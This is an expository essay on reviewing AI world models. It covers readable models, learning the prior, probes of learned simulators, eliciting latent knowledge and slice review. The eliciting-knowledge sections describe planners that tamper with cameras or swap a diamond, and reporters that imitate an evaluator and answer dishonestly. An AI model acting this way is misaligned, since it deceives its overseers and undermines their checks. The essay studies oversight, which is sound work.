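The third problem matters because the first two depend on each other. A program needs samples of an abstraction to learn it, but can't easily find those samples until it has learned the abstraction. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* covers this problem and is very short because Ruthenis had done little work on the problem. Reviewers therefore could not yet use the agenda, which was a plan for finding an algorithm.

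One funder, Thomas Larsen, gave the agenda $40,000 despite thinking it would probably fail. Larsen wrote on its funding page, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, that it was cheap and neglected, and would be important if it succeeded, which seems a reasonable view.

In the comments on *Research Agenda*, one reader argued that people can't read most of their own knowledge. Fluent speakers follow grammar rules they can't state, and good scientists often can't explain their taste in problems. Ruthenis replied that everything people consciously know, including all of science, is still an enormous readable structure. The reader answered that science is a collective effort, so it could accumulate only what people can explain to each other. The reader guessed, with huge uncertainty, that a readable model extracted from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6.

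Another reader pointed out that a short Python program can be very hard to understand, sometimes because it is short. Ruthenis agreed that part of the hope is that the universe doesn't require such programs. This objection seems the more serious one for a review, because textbooks repeat themselves to help readers, and compression would remove that repetition.

### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different approach called learning the prior, in which human judgement helps choose the model's contents. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI.

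Barnes gives the example of a set of photographs labelled with dog breeds, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A neural network could learn to label any picture with white pixels at the bottom as a husky, and would then fail to recognise huskies on grass. People would find that rule absurd, even though it fits the labelled photographs perfectly. The proposal uses their sense of what is plausible to choose between rules that fit equally well.

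The rules and other background claims form a readable text, called z. The method has three steps:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are, and how likely each known answer would be if z were true. AI models learn to imitate these judgements, because the search needs far more of them than people could supply.
2. A search finds the z with the highest total of log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where xᵢ is a past case and yᵢ is its known answer. The first term rewards plausibility and the second rewards fitting the data.
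3. People use the winning z to answer a random sample of the new cases, and an AI model learns to imitate those answers and does the rest.

The AI model in step 3 handles only the kind of case it trained on, because people have already used z to generalise from the old cases to the new ones. This is why the method is called imitative generalisation.

As a small example, suppose engineers consider three claims about when the haulage firm's bridge fails. The numbers below are natural logarithms, and values closer to zero are better.

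| Candidate for z | Plausibility to engineers | Fit to 50,000 safe crossings by single 18-tonne lorries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails if any one lorry weighs over 30 tonnes | −6.9 (0.1%) | 0 | −6.9 |
| It fails if the total load is over 30 tonnes | −1.6 (20%) | 0 | −1.6 |
| It fails if the total load is over 15 tonnes | −1.6 (20%) | About −230,000 | About −230,000 |

(The last fit assumes that each crossing has a 1% chance of success under the third claim.) The data rule out the third claim but can't distinguish between the first two. The engineers can choose between those two because they know that weights add up, and anyone who uses the claim they choose will predict that a convoy of two lorries breaks the bridge. The method wouldn't help in this way where people have poor intuitions about what is plausible.

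A z for a whole city or economy might take a person too long to read. Barnes hopes that AI assistance can solve this, through amplification or debate. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, quoting short passages from z, and a person judges. Barnes doubts that text can convey everything a neural network has learned, such as how proteins fold, and calls the idea more a research proposal than an algorithm.

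### Whether people can judge many claims one at a time

To predict what a convoy will do, a reviewer needs only the few claims in z about bridges and lorries. Judging whether z as a whole is plausible is harder because it depends on every claim. Geoffrey Irving argues in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) that people may be able to give a probability for each claim, but that nobody knows how to combine these probabilities.

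Irving's example uses four slightly different sentences, all saying that a husky is a big, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. If each has a probability of 90%, the probability that all four are true is still about 90%, because they are almost certainly either all true or all false. Adding an unrelated claim with a probability of 90%, such as that tomatoes are usually red, lowers this to about 81%. Each claim has the same probability, so the individual probabilities alone can't determine the probability that all the claims are true.

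If n claims each have a probability of 1 − ε, the probability that all are true can be anything from 1 − nε (or zero, if that is negative) to 1 − ε, depending on how the claims interact. For 1,000 claims at 99% each, the range is 0 to 99%. If each claim is 99.9999% certain, the probability that all 1,000 are true is at least 99.9%. Irving's objection is therefore weak for a module of well-established physics, but strong for one about how managers respond to shortages.

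Checking claims in pairs isn't always enough either. For example, a north gate and a south gate might each be open half the time, independently of each other. The claims "the north gate is open", "the south gate is open" and "exactly one gate is open" then each have a probability of 50%, and any two of them have a 25% chance of both being true, but all three can't be true together. If the third claim is instead "both gates are open or both are shut", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but there is now a 25% chance that all three are true.

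In the same document, Rohin Shah replies to Irving that debate could handle the problem. Suppose two AI systems give different probabilities for z, 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻²⁴. They split z in half, find which half they disagree about, and repeat until they reach a single sentence. A person then has to judge how probable that sentence is, given the rest of z. One debater could argue that nothing else in z affects the sentence's probability much, and the other could quote any passage that does.

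Irving answers that this seems to assume that people can work out the whole from pairs of claims, and that nobody has shown what the final exchange would look like. Irving hopes that some rule based on small groups of claims will be nearly right, with a known limit on the error. A cleverer AI system can't always exploit an approximation. For example, engineers can prove limits on the rounding errors in some calculations that no choice of inputs will exceed. Nobody has such a limit for human judgements about a large body of claims.

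Shah's reply works when a reviewer can see the problem from a few quoted sentences, as with the gates, but not when an inconsistency is spread over thousands of claims. Evan Hubinger, the third contributor, acknowledges the same weakness in a related scheme.

Good interfaces would remove much of the difficulty. If B is a good interface between modules M₁ and M₂, then P(M₁, M₂, B) = P(B) × P(M₁ | B) × P(M₂ | B). Reviewers could judge the interface, then each module given the interface, and multiply the results. Learning the prior therefore still depends on whether the world can be divided into modules, because its reviewers need sound interfaces as much as reviewers using any other approach.

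The boundary between modules also has to include whatever they share. In an example Irving borrows from the economist Tyler Cowen, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply responds weakly. Two teams could each approve a module that recommends one of these policies, even though the policies depend on contradictory assumptions. The conflict becomes visible if both modules have to read the supply response from one shared variable.

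### Errors that other parts hide

Climate models are among the largest world models that people have built from separate components, such as those for the atmosphere, oceans, clouds and ice. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to trace such a model's successes and failures to particular components. The components interact constantly while the model runs. Modellers also design new components to work with the existing ones, and later work comes to depend on quick fixes that nobody fully understands.

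Tuning also makes the parts of a model harder to review separately. Lenhard describes a parameter that controls how much moisture the air takes up. Modellers can't measure it directly, so they adjust it until the whole model gives realistic results, for instance for tropical cloud cover. They take all the other parameters as given, including the wrong ones, so the new value may compensate for an error elsewhere in the model.

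Suppose one module of a traffic model predicts 1,000 drivers on the ring road, and another predicts that each driver adds 5 seconds of delay. The true figures are 1,250 drivers and 4 seconds, so the errors cancel and the model's total of 5,000 seconds is exactly right. A reviewer who corrects only the first module will raise the total to 6,250 seconds and may well conclude that the correction was a mistake. A planner that uses the model will predict that taking 500 drivers off the road reduces the delay by 2,500 seconds, when the true reduction is only 2,000.

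Ryan O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do trace errors to components. When new emissions data made one American model too warm, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was how it produced clouds. An older study compared 15 models, some of which implied that the ocean carried heat north instead of south across much of the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers suspected that the models' clouds were the cause, and when they substituted corrections based on observations, the implied direction was correct.

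O'Loughlin instead attributes the failures that Lenhard and Winsberg cite to the kind of project that produced them, which compared dozens of models from different institutions. These models differed in many ways at once, and the people who understood each one were scattered. The comparisons couldn't follow the "first law of climate modeling" that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed in 1979, which was to make only one change at a time.

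O'Loughlin's examples refute the claim that nobody can ever trace an error. They are less reassuring for a review, because in each case the scientists started from a visibly wrong result. When two errors cancel out, there is no wrong result to investigate until a plan creates conditions in which they no longer cancel. Changing one component at a time can also miss errors that appear only when two components change together.

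Reviewers can still find hidden errors if they can measure what passes between the modules. In the traffic example, they could count the cars and time the delay per car separately. Modellers can help by fitting each module only to data about its own subject and using the whole model's results only as a test. This will usually make the overall fit worse, which is a drawback if people need good forecasts now. Modellers also can't do this for a parameter with no clear physical meaning, which is how Lenhard describes most parameters in the cloud components.

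A learned simulator is an extreme case, because training usually adjusts all its parameters at once to improve one overall score. The next section discusses whether anyone can find modules inside a trained network.

### Counting the pairs

Dividing a model into modules reduces the number of combinations of links to check. With 1,000 equal modules, only about 50 billion of the roughly 50 trillion pairs of links lie within the same module. The number of links stays the same, so checking them all would still take 40,000 working years.

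The 1,000 modules form 499,500 pairs. If a team needed eight hours to check how two modules interact, checking every pair would take about 2,000 working years. If each module interacted with only ten others, checking the 5,000 interacting pairs would take 20. So dividing the model saves effort only if most pairs don't interact.

A hierarchy can achieve nearly the same saving. Suppose reviewers put the modules in groups of ten, then put those groups in larger groups of ten, as Hora did with the watch, until a single group contains them all. This gives 111 groups with 45 pairs in each, or 4,995 pairs, a hundredth of the original number. This saving is possible only if each group affects the others only through its own interface.

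Reviewers who skip the other 494,505 pairs assume that none of them interact in a way the hierarchy misses. They could test this assumption by examining 3,000 of these pairs at random. If they found no missed interactions, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1%, or about 495 missed interactions among the skipped pairs. This check would take another 12 working years, and a few hundred unknown interactions might still include a disastrous one.

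A planner can also create interactions that did not exist when people drew the boundaries. Two hospitals that order medicines separately may barely affect each other. If one planner starts ordering for both from the same cheapest supplier, a fire at that supplier's warehouse will leave both without medicines. Past data would have shown two independent modules, so reviewers should check the boundaries again whenever a plan coordinates things that used to run separately.

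## Reading a learned model's internal representations

Reviewers can't judge a learned simulator by reading its parameters, but they can examine its activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as it makes a prediction. The parameters are fixed after training, but the activations change with each input, so they may carry information about the situation being simulated, such as how much weight is on a bridge. Interpretability researchers try to find that information and work out what the network does with it. If they could do so reliably, people could review a learned simulator much as they review an explicit model.

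### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small separate model that predicts some fact about the situation from the activations. Suppose the haulage firm replaces its bridge rule with a learned simulator, and reviewers want to know whether it represents the total load on the bridge. They could proceed as follows:

1. Run the simulator on several thousand recorded situations in which they know the load, and save the activations h of one layer of the network.
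2. Using most of these situations, fit a formula ŷ = w·h + b, choosing the weights w and the constant b to bring ŷ as close as possible to the true load.
3. Test the formula on the remaining situations. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average load. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.
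4. Repeat this with the simulator's raw input in place of the activations, and with an untrained network. If these score just as well, the result says nothing about what the simulator learned.

If the probe passes, reviewers can conclude that a simple formula can recover the load from the layer's activations, but not yet that the simulator uses this information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables. The probe may also have found something other than the load. If every recorded lorry crossed alone, the total load always equalled the weight of one lorry, so a probe that tracked the weight of a single lorry would also pass. Reviewers would need records with two lorries on the bridge to distinguish the two quantities.

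Reviewers can test whether the simulator uses the information by changing its activations. They push the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a heavier load, h′ = h + αŵ, where ŵ is w scaled to length one and α is the size of the push. They then let the simulator finish its prediction. If pushing the reading from 18 tonnes to 36 makes the simulator predict a collapse, that direction affects the prediction in the right way, although a real convoy might still leave the reading at 18.

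*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a toolkit that makes these tests easier to run on different kinds of world model. It can replay a recorded sequence with some activations overwritten, so reviewers can see how the change alters the whole predicted future and not only the next step.

| Result | What reviewers can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
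| A probe reads the load accurately | The layer contains the information | The simulator may ignore it, or the probe may have found another quantity |
| Raising the reading makes the simulator predict a collapse | This direction affects the prediction in the right way | Real convoys may not raise the reading |
| Convoys raise the reading, and the prediction changes by the right amount | This part of the simulator works in the conditions tested | Other conditions, and the rest of the simulator |

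### Two Atari simulators

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied both methods to two learned simulators of Atari video games, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), an agent trained inside IRIS, with only two hours of real play to learn from, reached superhuman scores on 10 of 26 games. DIAMOND generates each new frame by removing noise from an image.

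Zhang used 10,000 frames from each of two games, with the true positions taken from the game's memory. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The best simple probes had these R² scores:

| What the probe predicted | From raw pixels | From IRIS | From DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball's height | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
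| Paddle's position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score aren't evidence about the simulators, because a probe can read both straight from the pixels. The ball is more informative, since the simulators clearly make its position easier to read. But with an R² of 0.58, the typical error is still 65% as large as it would be if the probe always guessed the average height. The height determines when the ball reaches the paddle, so a reviewer couldn't rely on the probe to tell whether the simulated player was about to miss. Both simulators did better in Pong, a simpler game, with R² of at least 0.95 for the ball.

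A probe can fail to find information that a model does hold, if the information is in a form too complicated for that probe. In one late layer of DIAMOND, a probe using a simple formula scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, but one using a small neural network scored 0.91.

Zhang reports interventions for only one layer of IRIS, on Breakout. The size of the push to the layer's activations correlated with the size of the change in the predictions at 0.96 or higher, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the simulator uses these representations. This evidence seems weaker than it sounds, because pushing a network's activations further in almost any direction will usually change its output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the simulated ball moved the right way. Pushes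 along the direction associated with the ball had about a sixteenth of the effect of pushes along the one associated with the paddle.

As Zhang acknowledges, the probes used single frames, so they could miss anything that depends on several frames, such as the ball's speed. Probes of the part of IRIS that compresses each frame already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes of the part that predicts the next frame scored only slightly higher, at 0.85. So the study is fairly good evidence of where these simulators store the current state of a game, but poor evidence about the rules they use to predict the next state, which a planner depends on.

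### An accurate position on an incoherent map

A network can store the current state correctly and still be wrong about how states connect. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. The trained models passed the usual tests for having learned the street map. They nearly always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

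The researchers then used a stricter test, which checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection when the destination was also the same. A model with a coherent map should do so, because the legal continuations are identical. They also replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, and counted how often the models still completed a valid route.

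| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations after both routes (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

With even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of the first model's routes that were valid fell to 69%. An unusual plan tests a planner's world model in the same way a detour does, so reviewers should worry most about this kind of failure.

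The third model is harder to interpret. The street map that researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a much better reconstruction. Yet the model handled detours well, completing 97% of routes even when half the turns were random. A world model can apparently be incoherent by a strict standard and still be adequate for some purposes. Training on more varied routes clearly helped.

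The board game Othello allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence. Researchers led by Kenneth Li had trained transformers on lists of Othello moves, without showing them a board, and found that probes could recover the position of the pieces. This became a standard example of a network learning a world model by itself. Vafa and colleagues tested two of these models, which had scored similarly on the earlier tests. A reviewer with only the probe results could not have told which one to trust. The model trained on synthetic games passed the stricter tests and played on almost perfectly when the researchers forced it off its chosen moves. The model trained on championship games failed as soon as they did this, and it treated most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different ones.

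### Good orbits from bad physics

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked for a world model differently. They reasoned that a network that has learned a system's laws should apply them when it learns a new task from a little data. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law determines from the two masses and the distance between them.

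The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they ran the same search on a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

The same study suggests that such networks instead learn enough of the board for the task they are trained on. When the researchers trained Othello models to output the board, the models often got it wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged. The equivalent for a planner's world model would be learning enough to predict ordinary days.

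*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to find one cause of the bad physics. The orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that symbol 3,000 is next to symbol 3,001. It had to learn where each symbol belonged, and a probe for the true coordinate scored only 0.86. Points on a circular orbit appeared inside the network as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network misplaces planets this way, it can't accurately work out the distances between them, let alone the force.

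Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make long predictions stable. A model given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler did. A model given only the last few positions developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's theory. Both made good predictions, but only the second had a representation that would help with a question about forces. This is encouraging for reviewers because it shows that a probe can diagnose a fault and that builders can sometimes correct it, although it helped a great deal that the right answer was already known.

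### Whether the tests drew out everything

Behavioural tests can also miss a world model that a network does have. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, from 2025, argues that a poor result doesn't prove that a network lacks a robust world model. Anyone who draws that conclusion should either support it with interpretability or explain why the test fully drew out what the network could do. The orbit model, for instance, might have represented forces in some form that a little extra training on force vectors did not bring out.

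This is a fair objection to the conclusion that a model lacks some information, but it matters less when deciding whether to let a planner use the model. If a simulator represents the total load on a bridge but wrongly predicts that a convoy will cross safely, the planner will still send the convoy. The hidden information would protect people only if they could extract it before acting on the prediction.

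### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why getting information out of a learned model by asking it questions is harder than it seems. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. A learned predictor takes a camera's view and a series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A planner searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

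The planner might find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering, so people would like to use that representation to find out whether the diamond is really there. They could attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions, but they can supply correct answers only for situations they understand.

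Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether they are inside the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

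| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

People can check only the first two rows, where the answers are identical, so the training scores can't distinguish the reporters. If people make mistakes, the wrong reporter scores higher. For example, if they label 1,000 questions and make ten predictable errors, the human simulator will match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990.

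More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable planner would in effect search for a way around them all. Probes have the same weakness as reporters. A probe for "the diamond is in the vault", trained on cases that people understand, might instead detect "a person would think the diamond is in the vault".

### What the impossibility theorem proves

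In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by causes, some of which the developers can't observe. A question asks for the value of one variable. An answer is honest if it is the value the AI system considers most probable, so an honest answer can be wrong. The theorem makes five main assumptions:

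- The training score depends only on things the developers can observe.
- The developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both.
- The system is never mistaken about what it observes.
- An evaluator gives an answer full marks if it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and no marks otherwise.
- The training method is "indifferent": for all the developers know, it may produce any system whose answers get the best possible score in training.

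According to the theorem, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere, the trained system may simulate the evaluator instead of being honest.

In training, the rules "give the most probable value" and "give the answer the evaluator will give" always produce the same answers, so a system that follows the second rule everywhere gets the best possible score. Because the method does not distinguish between systems with that score, it may produce this one, which will answer dishonestly wherever the evaluator is wrong.

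A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system with the best possible score is dishonest. This result requires further conditions, including that the system's answers affect only its score.

The main theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It proves only that honesty isn't certain, and doesn't estimate how likely it is. The proof also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. The theorem would not apply if developers could show that training favours direct translators, perhaps because translation takes less computation than simulating a person, or if they could use interpretability to reject systems that simulate the evaluator. Nobody has a reliable way to do either, so the warning still applies. The theorem may also understate the developers' problem, because a real network may divide the world into variables that match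 no human concept.

### Bengio's reply

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people can get enough assurance without solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). His *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* proposes a predictor that, like the laws of physics, has no preference about what happens. Its builders would rewrite its training data so that every statement was true. A proved theorem would appear as a fact, while a claim from a website would appear as "someone wrote this", which is true even if the claim is false. People could then ask about facts directly, and the answer should reflect the evidence instead of imitating what a person would say.

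For each statement, the predictor would answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, the worst it can do is answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out. People could trust its confident answers and treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. Future harm is rarely certain, so they would ask about its probability. A statement such as "The probability of harm is below 1%" is either true or false given the evidence, even though nobody knows whether the harm will happen.

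This would suit a safety check well because the predictor would err only on the side of caution. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and nobody knows how close a real predictor would come to that limit. Friedl and colleagues also say that their results apply to systems like Bengio's. The main risk is that the predictor learns "true" to mean "what a careful person would certify as true", in which case it could confidently report that the fake diamond is real. Bengio acknowledges that the meanings of such statements might drift, but considers this unlikely and suggests building tests for it. The approach would also be of little use if the predictor answered "unknown" about most plans worth trying.

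Bengio also argues that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that distorts its answers to pursue some goal, because pursuing a goal takes many correct choices in a row. If one move in 100 is good in Go, a random player has a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of making 100 good moves in a row. But training doesn't pick predictors at random, so the rarity of such predictors offers little assurance if training rewards them. Bengio accepts this, and would prevent the predictor from learning from the effects of its own predictions.

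### Whether a readable world model would be enough

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis argues that if people could fully read and edit an AI system's world model, they could align the system even if its goals and plans stayed opaque. Ruthenis's later agenda aims to build a world model that people can read from the start.

A readable world model could help because people care about things in the world, such as a diamond, while training usually bases rewards on sensor readings. Developers could find the variable that represents the diamond and train the system to protect the diamond. They could also keep only the world model and write a new planner to search over it, which would remove any goals the old system had learned.

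Ruthenis expects world models to be easier to read than goals or habits of behaviour. Many parts of a system have to use the world model, so it should store information in consistent formats, and someone who worked out those formats could decode all of it at once. Ruthenis also expects different minds to arrive at similar concepts because the concepts reflect how the world is structured.

Current networks give mixed support to the idea of a unified world model, as Ruthenis acknowledges. Researchers once edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. Editing a fact about cheese also didn't change what the model said about particular cheeses. If the model had a single store of facts, both edits would have changed its answers to the related questions. Ruthenis suspects this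 is partly because researchers have failed to find the unified model and partly because it appears only in more capable systems. For instance, a system that argues with its opponent during a chess game would benefit from combining its knowledge of arguing and chess, because an angry opponent may play worse.

That may turn out to be right, but for now a network may hold several partial versions of one concept and lack other concepts altogether. The orbit model behaved as though it had a different law of gravity for each sample. A haulage simulator might represent a bridge's load in one way for ordinary traffic and another way for roadworks, and a reviewer who found and approved the first would know nothing about the second. Inspecting single units doesn't help much either, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Networks also use some methods unlike anything a person would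 look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, where the count wraps round as on a clock, using a wave-based method that researchers understood only in retrospect.

Even a complete decoding of a large simulator could leave reviewers with an explicit model of ten million links to check. Someone would still have to decide which of the model's variables the system should protect.

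### What the tools can do now

Researchers who try to reverse-engineer a network usually divide it into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test the hypothesis. Some leading groups have recently given this less priority. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems directly.

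Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on December 3 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, since recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and people therefore learn less from reading what they write.

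Translating a network's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One such tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's later output, and uses this to list the concepts the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. In their tests, this version was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Because people don't train the lens on answers they have checked, the lens may partly avoid the problem of the human simulator. But it describes a network in words, and a simulator of traffic or disease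 may rely on quantities that have no name.

Reviewers could still use tools like these to design targeted tests. Suppose a reading suggests that the haulage simulator treats a convoy as a single lorry. Reviewers can run the simulator with two lorries on the bridge and see whether it predicts a collapse, so they don't have to trust the reading.

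## Reviewing only the parts a plan depends on

Most of a large world model has no bearing on any single plan. A plan to repair a bridge doesn't depend on how the model predicts crop prices, so people checking that plan's safety can ignore the links about crops. They need to check the plan's slice, which is the set of variables that are both effects of the plan and causes of an outcome in the safety specification. If a program can find the slice reliably, people may be able to review a plan thoroughly even though they could never review the whole model.

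### A new water source for a town

Suppose a planner proposes that a town take its drinking water from a river instead of a lake, and the safety specification limits how much extra illness this may cause. The town's explicit model has 1,000 variables, not counting the plan and illness themselves, and 3,000 links. A program can find the slice in three steps:

1. Start at the plan, follow the links forwards and mark every variable they reach. These are the plan's 200 effects.
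2. Start at illness, follow the links backwards and mark every variable they reach. These are the 300 direct and indirect causes of illness.
3. Keep the 40 variables that have both marks.

| | Causes illness | Does not cause illness |
|---|---|---|
| The plan affects it | 40, such as lead in tap water | 160, such as boat traffic on the river |
| The plan does not affect it | 260, such as the number of lead pipes | 540, such as library opening hours |

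The program looks at each link at most twice, so even a model with ten million links would take only seconds.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a theorem that supports this method. A decision can't affect an outcome through a variable unless a chain of links runs from the decision through that variable to the outcome. If there is such a chain, the decision does affect the outcome through that variable in at least one model with the same links, so a reviewer can't rule out the variable from the links alone. They wanted to identify what an AI system might gain by controlling. For example, a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks may gain from changing its users' opinions, because opinions lie on a chain from posts to clicks.

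The average variable has three direct causes, so about 123 links lead into the 40 variables and illness. At eight hours per link, one person could check them in about six months, compared with 12 years for all 3,000 links.

Many of those 123 links start outside the slice. For example, river water is more corrosive than lake water, so it dissolves more lead from old pipes. The plan doesn't change the number of lead pipes, so that number isn't in the slice, but it affects how much harm the plan does. With no lead pipes the corrosive water does little, and with 5,000 it could poison much of the town. In the kind of model Everitt and colleagues use, each variable is a function of all its direct causes together, so reviewers can't judge the effect of one cause without knowing the values of the others.

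Reviewers can stop tracing causes at the lead pipes if someone can count the pipes. If they have to rely on the model's estimate, they also need to check the links behind that estimate, and perhaps the links behind those. At worst, they would have to check all of the links that lead into the 300 causes of illness, about 900 in total. They also need to know which values occur together. If the houses with lead pipes are also the ones with the most babies, an estimate based on the town's averages will understate the harm.

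How much slicing shortens the review depends heavily on how the links are arranged. If the 3,000 links joined variables at random, a typical plan would affect about 94% of the variables, and its slice would contain nearly 900 of them. Slice review therefore works best on models that divide into fairly separate modules.

### Why slices are sound for programs and circuits

Software engineers have used slices for decades. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) defines a slice as a shorter program that gives the same values for the variables of interest. One example is a 12-line program that calculates a sum and a total. To find the slice for the total, a slicer works backwards from the last line, collecting the statements that could have changed the total, the variables those statements used, and the conditions that determined whether they ran. It leaves out the statements that affect only the sum.

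In their survey of the same title, *Program Slicing*, Binkley and Gallagher also describe the forward slice, which contains everything that a given value affects. The slice of a world model is the overlap between a forward slice from the plan and a backward slice from the outcome.

Hardware engineers use a similar method called cone-of-influence reduction. They start with the variables in the property they want to check, then repeatedly add every variable that helps determine the next value of one they already have. Nothing outside the resulting cone can affect whether the property holds. Biere, Clarke and colleagues applied this to 20 properties of five circuits in *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking* (1999). The method reduced one circuit from 371 one-bit memory elements to 77, but another only from 209 to 150.

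These methods are sound because the dependencies can be read from a complete text. A circuit description lists every input to every component, and a program's statements name the variables they use. Where the text leaves a dependency unclear, the slicer includes every possible one. For example, if the variable a statement changes can't be known until the program runs, the slicer includes every variable it could be.

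A slice can therefore be larger than necessary, and Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest one. But extra material only adds work. *Formal Verification of Complex Properties on PLC Programs* (Darvas, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2014) deals with software that controls industrial equipment at the physics laboratory CERN. The standard tool kept every variable that appeared in any condition. The paper's method also discarded conditions that could not affect the property being checked, so it produced smaller slices without changing the answer.

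The text of the town's model is complete in the same sense, so its slice contains everything through which the plan can change the model's prediction of illness. But the text doesn't describe the town completely.

The PowerPC study also suggests a way to handle causes outside the slice. Biere and colleagues let the inputs each circuit receives from the rest of the processor take any value, instead of modeling them. A property that holds for all input values also holds for the ones that actually occur, so a proof obtained this way is valid. But the tests also reported violations of 12 of the 20 properties, and all of these seem to be false alarms caused by inputs that could never occur. The town's reviewers could similarly assume that every pipe is made of lead. They would need to count the lead pipes only if the plan turned out to be unsafe under that assumption, since it might still be safe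 with the real number.

### The argument for slice review

The argument that reviewers can approve a plan after checking only its slice has four premises:

1. The plan affects illness only through the slice.
2. The program computed the slice correctly.
3. The links into the slice and into illness are right at the values the plan would produce.
4. Reviewers can judge whether those links are right.

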